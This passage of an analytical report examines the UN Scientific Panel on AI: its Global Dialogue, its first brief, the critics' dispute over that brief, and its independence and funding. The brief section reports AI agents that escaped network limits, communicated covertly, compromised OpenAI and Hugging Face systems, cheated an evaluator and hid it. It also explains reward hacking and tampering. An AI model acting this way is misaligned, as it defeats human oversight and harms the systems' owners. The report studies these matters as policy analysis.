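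This is roughly what the Advisory Body suggested when it said a UN panel could build on the British assessment. Building on that assessment saves work and brings findings from a smaller group of countries to all 193 UN members. But the two reports share a chair and many sources, so their agreement on AI's risks should not count as two independent confirmations. The Panel adds most on development, languages and access, which the Safety Report was not designed to cover in as much depth.

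### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its report in Geneva on 6 July, the first day of the Dialogue. More than 3,000 participants attended over the two days, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

Bengio reminded the meeting that the report makes no policy recommendations and that making them was the governments' job. He then went well beyond its text, saying that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely steering AI and adding, "in my opinion, this path is seriously dangerous". Guterres had already drawn three warnings from the report, about speed, power and truth, and called for common safety baselines for the most advanced systems and a pledge by companies to protect children. Although Bengio made clear that his opinion was his own, a minister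 in the hall that morning could easily have thought the Panel had recommended a policy programme.

Governments mostly used the report to support what they already wanted. According to the United Nations transcript, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the report confirmed developing countries' long-standing concerns about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. The group wanted permanent support for building capacity and new voluntary ways to finance it. Spain's minister pointed to cyber, biological and democratic risks and called for independent evaluation of AI systems. Luxembourg's prime minister thanked the Panel for a "useful report" and argued for binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. China's industry minister did not mention the report and proposed equal rights to develop AI, more open-source cooperation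 and a balance between development and safety.

Tanner and colleagues report that the European Union asked for independent science that all sides could trust as a starting point, and warned countries against a race to the bottom. The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and preserving liberty.

The Panel's report covers a wide range of issues without ranking them, which makes it easy to welcome but less useful for deciding what to do first. Participants disagreed about that. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Panel's findings support both priorities.

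The co-chairs' summary leans towards the governments' priorities. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
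- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

The first two points closely follow the Panel's argument that access to AI is of limited use without the capacity to shape it. The Panel's more alarming findings, on deceptive models and the lack of reliable methods for controlling agents, are not among the four points. Either governments disagreed on them or did not discuss them enough for the co-chairs to report convergence. Governments will have another chance to discuss them on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets in New York to discuss the Panel's next annual report, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

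### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July the Panel announced plans for briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Its first brief, published on 21 September in an "advance unedited version", instead covered incidents involving AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July 2026, without a human directing the individual steps, these agents got around limits on their network access, communicated when they should have been separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.

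The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the incident as a warning of one way loss of control could occur, meaning that humans could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The members drew on disclosures from both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Their argument has three conditions.

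The first condition is a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what people intended. Training can produce such goals because it rewards whatever the developer can measure. A system may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly (reward hacking), or to interfere with the process that assigns the reward (reward tampering). The second is capability, because a more capable system is better at finding loopholes and concealing what it has done. The third is a permissive environment, where the system has enough access and weak enough controls to act on the goal.

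The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and the Panel finds that no reliable estimate exists. The brief argues that stopping the agents in this case does not show that humans could stop more capable ones. That is correct, but the incident does not show that humans would be unable to stop them either. It is good evidence that agents can behave this way outside an experiment designed to provoke it, but a poor basis for estimating how often they will.

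The Panel also points out that such failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough of them to spot every pattern. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar problems and offers these approaches as options, without recommending any.

### The dispute over the brief

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) raised four objections in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. One is about the Panel's own lack of transparency, which bears on its independence, and the other three are about the brief.

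They first ask why the Panel chose this case and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents. In their view, it was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. On its page, the Panel calls the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet". The choice seems defensible. The Preliminary Report had already described agents as a major new problem for governance, and two months later there was a well-documented example. Poor security can explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to or why they hid their cheating. The drawback is that governments had put capacity-building first, while the Panel's first brief was about a risk that many of them had hardly mentioned.

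The second objection is to language that makes software sound human. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief's disclaimer that words such as "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and "do not imply humanlike minds". But elsewhere the brief describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group, and compares their written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. The critics are right on this point, because "willingly" attributes a motive and the disclaimer doesn't cover it.

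They go further and argue that the agents' notes and messages reflect only output that is plausible given the training data and the context. Even if that is true, the messages accompanied real intrusions into computers, and an investigator would be foolish to ignore them. The notes can help predict what a system will do next, even if they reveal nothing about any experience the system may have.

The third and most important objection is that the brief, as Tucker and colleagues think, treats corporate misconduct as a technical problem. They write that the system did what its makers built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, which led to harmful shortcuts. They argue that existing liability law would be reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

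The brief's disclaimer attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The brief also discusses civil liability as an established way to make those responsible pay some of the costs, and how insurers could encourage safer conduct. But it adds that applying liability to advanced AI raises hard questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays when losses are too large for one firm. Critics say alignment and technical controls get far more attention.

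The critics and the Panel disagree less than the critics' title suggests, and mainly about emphasis. The critics describe a fixed goal, blocked alternatives and weak rules, which is close to the Panel's first and third conditions. The Panel could have examined liability in more depth without recommending it, as it did for aviation and nuclear power. But a court would still need technical evidence about why the agents acted as they did and which precautions would have stopped them.

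A court may soon have to consider that. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

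## How independent is the Panel, and which governments accept it?

An open call for the Panel's first members ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The final list had 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions.

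The General Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States had requested the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Governments miss UN votes for many reasons, so those 72 did not necessarily oppose the Panel, but only about three fifths of the membership voted for the appointments. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries.

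### The American objection

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would work with "like-minded nations" instead. She also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

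The Panel cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, as the United Nations explains in its FAQ, so governments cede no authority over AI to it. The objection makes more sense as a worry that the Panel could lead to international rules. At the same meeting, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI, and Spain's delegate said that no state could build the necessary frameworks alone. A US official who opposes international rules could reasonably expect other governments to cite the Panel when arguing for them, as Luxembourg's prime minister did in Geneva five months later.

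China and Russia, presumably the governments Lovelace mainly had in mind, have three of the 40 members between them. Those three may find it hard to contradict their governments, even though they serve in a personal capacity. But they cannot block a report or outvote the other 37.

The complaint about the selection is partly right. The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its FAQ does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40 or identify the members nominated by governments. Mexico's delegate praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the selection, but this praise does not explain how it was done.

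Ukraine objected only to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate had "serious reservations" about him and saw a possible conflict of interest in his management post at a state-owned bank. Ukraine supported the Panel itself and joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject Neznamov without withholding its support from the other 39 people.

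### From consensus to a vote

Six months earlier, the same US administration had let the founding resolution pass without a vote. It could have asked for one, since at the same meeting it requested a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against. The UN's summary of the meeting records no American statement on the AI resolution.

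The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the consensus as a sign of "broad support". Most governments probably did support the text, but adoption without a vote only means that nobody asked for one, and a government may let through a text it dislikes.

The United States did not sponsor the resolution either, although Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* names it as the sponsor. The UN General Assembly's record shows that the Assembly's President submitted the draft. The mistake probably comes from an earlier resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the United States led. More than 120 other countries backed that text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The US government promoted principles for AI through the General Assembly in March 2024, but by February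 2026 it was telling the Assembly that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

It is less clear what changed between August 2025 and February 2026. Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that the choice of members mattered. But the United States could have made her argument about the UN's mandate in August, before the Panel existed.

The United States cannot stop the Panel on its own. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members, and US officials still attended the Global Dialogue in July. But US opposition probably limits the Panel's access to information, because most of the leading AI companies are American, the Panel cannot make them share anything, and their own government has given them little reason to volunteer it.

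### What China and other supporters want

China voted for the appointments. According to UNRIC, its delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China's support is for a Panel that concentrates on spreading AI's benefits. It is harder to predict how China would respond to unwelcome findings about its own companies, since the Panel's first brief was about an American company.

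Other supporters had conditions too. Cyprus spoke for the European Union and 15 other countries, including Canada, Australia, South Korea and Israel, and called scientific independence "essential" to the Panel's legitimacy. Iran's delegate wanted developing countries to be heard. The United Kingdom made the most specific request, asking the members to agree on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures.

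### Members with company jobs

Oweke doubts that the Panel has enough protection from big technology companies, because four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms. He does not name them, but they are presumably the first four people in this table, which draws on the United Nations' *Panel Members*:

| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Head of the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
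| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leader of AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director for human-centric AI |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |

Counting only American firms understates the Panel's ties to industry. Besides Neznamov and Orús, members with such ties include Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud but now runs a research laboratory, and several academics who have started AI companies. The UN's list shows nobody with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

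These jobs give some members a financial interest in the industry they assess, but are not evidence that those members changed anything in the reports. The Preliminary Report criticises companies, including the members' employers, for largely designing the safety tests for their own models. But members could also influence a report by choosing not to raise a point, and outsiders would never see that. Oweke adds that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

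All 40 members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from "any Government or other source", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The promise covers employers, and UN regulations on conduct also apply, but a member may still care about an employer's success. Excluding company researchers altogether would deprive the Panel of people who know how the leading models are built, because private firms build most of them.

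Companies can also shape the Panel's conclusions through the evidence it uses. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made this point in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), a week after the report appeared. They observed that the Panel warns against developers assessing themselves, yet bases many of its claims about AI capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. The Panel can only synthesise existing research, so it cannot avoid this entirely, but it could state who produced each important figure and how far anyone else has checked it.

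### Bengio's other roles

Yoshua Bengio's ties are mostly to AI safety research and to governments. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a research programme run by the UK AI Security Institute awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. Bengio sits on that programme's advisory board, which the British government says has no part in choosing grants. He also belongs to the EU's scientific panel on its AI Act and advises Canada's AI safety institute.

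Kahl raises this as a question for the institutions that appoint Bengio and makes no allegation against him. Each institution may check its own appointment properly while no one examines how the roles interact.

The most relevant overlap for the UN Panel is in subject matter. Its first brief was about misaligned AI agents, and Bengio's non-profit receives money for alignment research. Tucker and colleagues had already complained in July that the Panel's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not question anyone's integrity, but they wanted to know how the Panel had chosen and ranked its topics, which seems a fair request. The overlap itself proves little, since people who study a danger usually do so because they think it matters, and Bengio is one of 40 members.

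### The Byline Times investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the brief came out, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the Panel's donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Panel assesses.

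The tie is to people who funded the companies, so it is less direct than taking money from the companies themselves. It could still matter if those funders stand to gain from the companies' success or want the Panel to adopt their view of AI.

The headline quotes a single word from the UN, "conflicts". The UN may have been admitting that somebody's judgement was compromised, or routinely stating that members had declared their interests and that it was managing them. Two months later, Kahl reported that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from work on particular subjects, which gives some support to the second reading. If so, the UN probably knew about some conflicts from the start. A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but showing that it altered a finding requires evidence from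 the drafting.

### Who pays for the Panel

The Preliminary Report thanks four donors for money and help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, so the UN's "existing resources" were evidently not enough.

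No AI company is on the list, although the founding resolution would have allowed it. Spain has the most visible stake in the Panel. It helped lead the negotiations, offered to host the first meeting in person, and then donated. Spain therefore has an interest in the Panel's survival, but not obviously in any particular conclusion.

Tucker and colleagues complain that the report doesn't give the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and help in kind. They add that this is "not evidence of capture", but they find it awkward that a body warning about concentrated power depends on funding from three rich countries and a technology-industry fortune. Naming the donors arguably satisfies the wording of the resolution's rule on public contributions, but readers cannot tell whether one donor paid for a tenth of the work or nearly all of it.

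That matters because a donor who pays for most of the work can influence it without asking for anything, since the Panel's staff would know what they stood to lose if the donor stopped paying. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, discloses below the article that it has also received Omidyar money.

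### The UN offices behind the Panel

Governments' wish to keep UN agencies at a distance extended to the Panel's secretariat. According to Oweke, they were unwilling to give it to ODET and wanted the UN to draw on its Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the many UN bodies working in the field. The founding resolution mentions the working group but not ODET, though it does not rule ODET out and leaves the arrangements to the Secretary-General.

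In practice, ODET coordinates the secretariat. The Preliminary Report lists its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator, and all eight people responsible for coordination, fundraising and communications work for ODET. Other parts of the UN supply the rest:

- Three people from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting.
- Nine rapporteurs come from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN human rights office, the UN's industrial development agency and its peace operations department.

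Under a special rule, the three editors and drafters answer to the Panel on the content and language of what they write, and to the university only on administrative matters. They must still meet the secretariat's deadlines and share their drafts with it. The rule is a sensible safeguard because the person who words a summary can easily change its meaning.

The rule does not cover the nine rapporteurs. A rapporteur usually records what a meeting discussed, which involves deciding what was important. UNESCO and the ITU have their own AI programmes, and Oweke describes UN bodies lobbying governments to protect such mandates. UNESCO, the ITU and ODET also reviewed the candidates for the Panel.

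The United Nations' FAQ says the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" but can give "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". According to Oweke, this goes beyond the administrative and logistical help that governments had in mind. ODET therefore has more of a role than some governments wanted, though this does not show that it has changed a finding. The Panel's 40 members have full-time jobs elsewhere and could hardly produce a yearly report without substantial help.

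### The complaint about opacity

In their October criticism of the first brief, Tucker and colleagues named the Panel's "structural opacity" as one of four problems. The July article by the Umeå group explains what they want:

- a published method for weighing evidence and choosing priorities
- summaries of meetings and replies to expert comments
- a clear account of disagreements
- every member's declaration of interests
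- a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal
- a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat

The founding resolution gives governments no power to filter the Panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. One of the critics' July charges, that it was unclear whether governments could do this, is therefore weak.

Their complaint about disagreement is harder to settle. The first report records no dissent, which may mean that the members really agreed, or that they softened the text until nobody objected. Drafting records would help show which.

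The charge about declarations of interest is the strongest. The public cannot see what members have disclosed to the UN. Other scientific bodies vary in how much they reveal, as the July article points out. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

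If Kahl is right about the checks before nomination, the Panel's approach is closest to the IPCC's, except that it has no known committee to review members' interests during their term. That would not be scandalous, but the public would have to rely on the UN's word in cases like the one Byline Times raised. Publishing the declarations would let people judge for themselves.

The Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy. Bengio described some of its working methods to the General Assembly in June, and the Preliminary Report has a page on its process and its members' independence. Neither provides the written procedures Britain requested on the day of the appointments.
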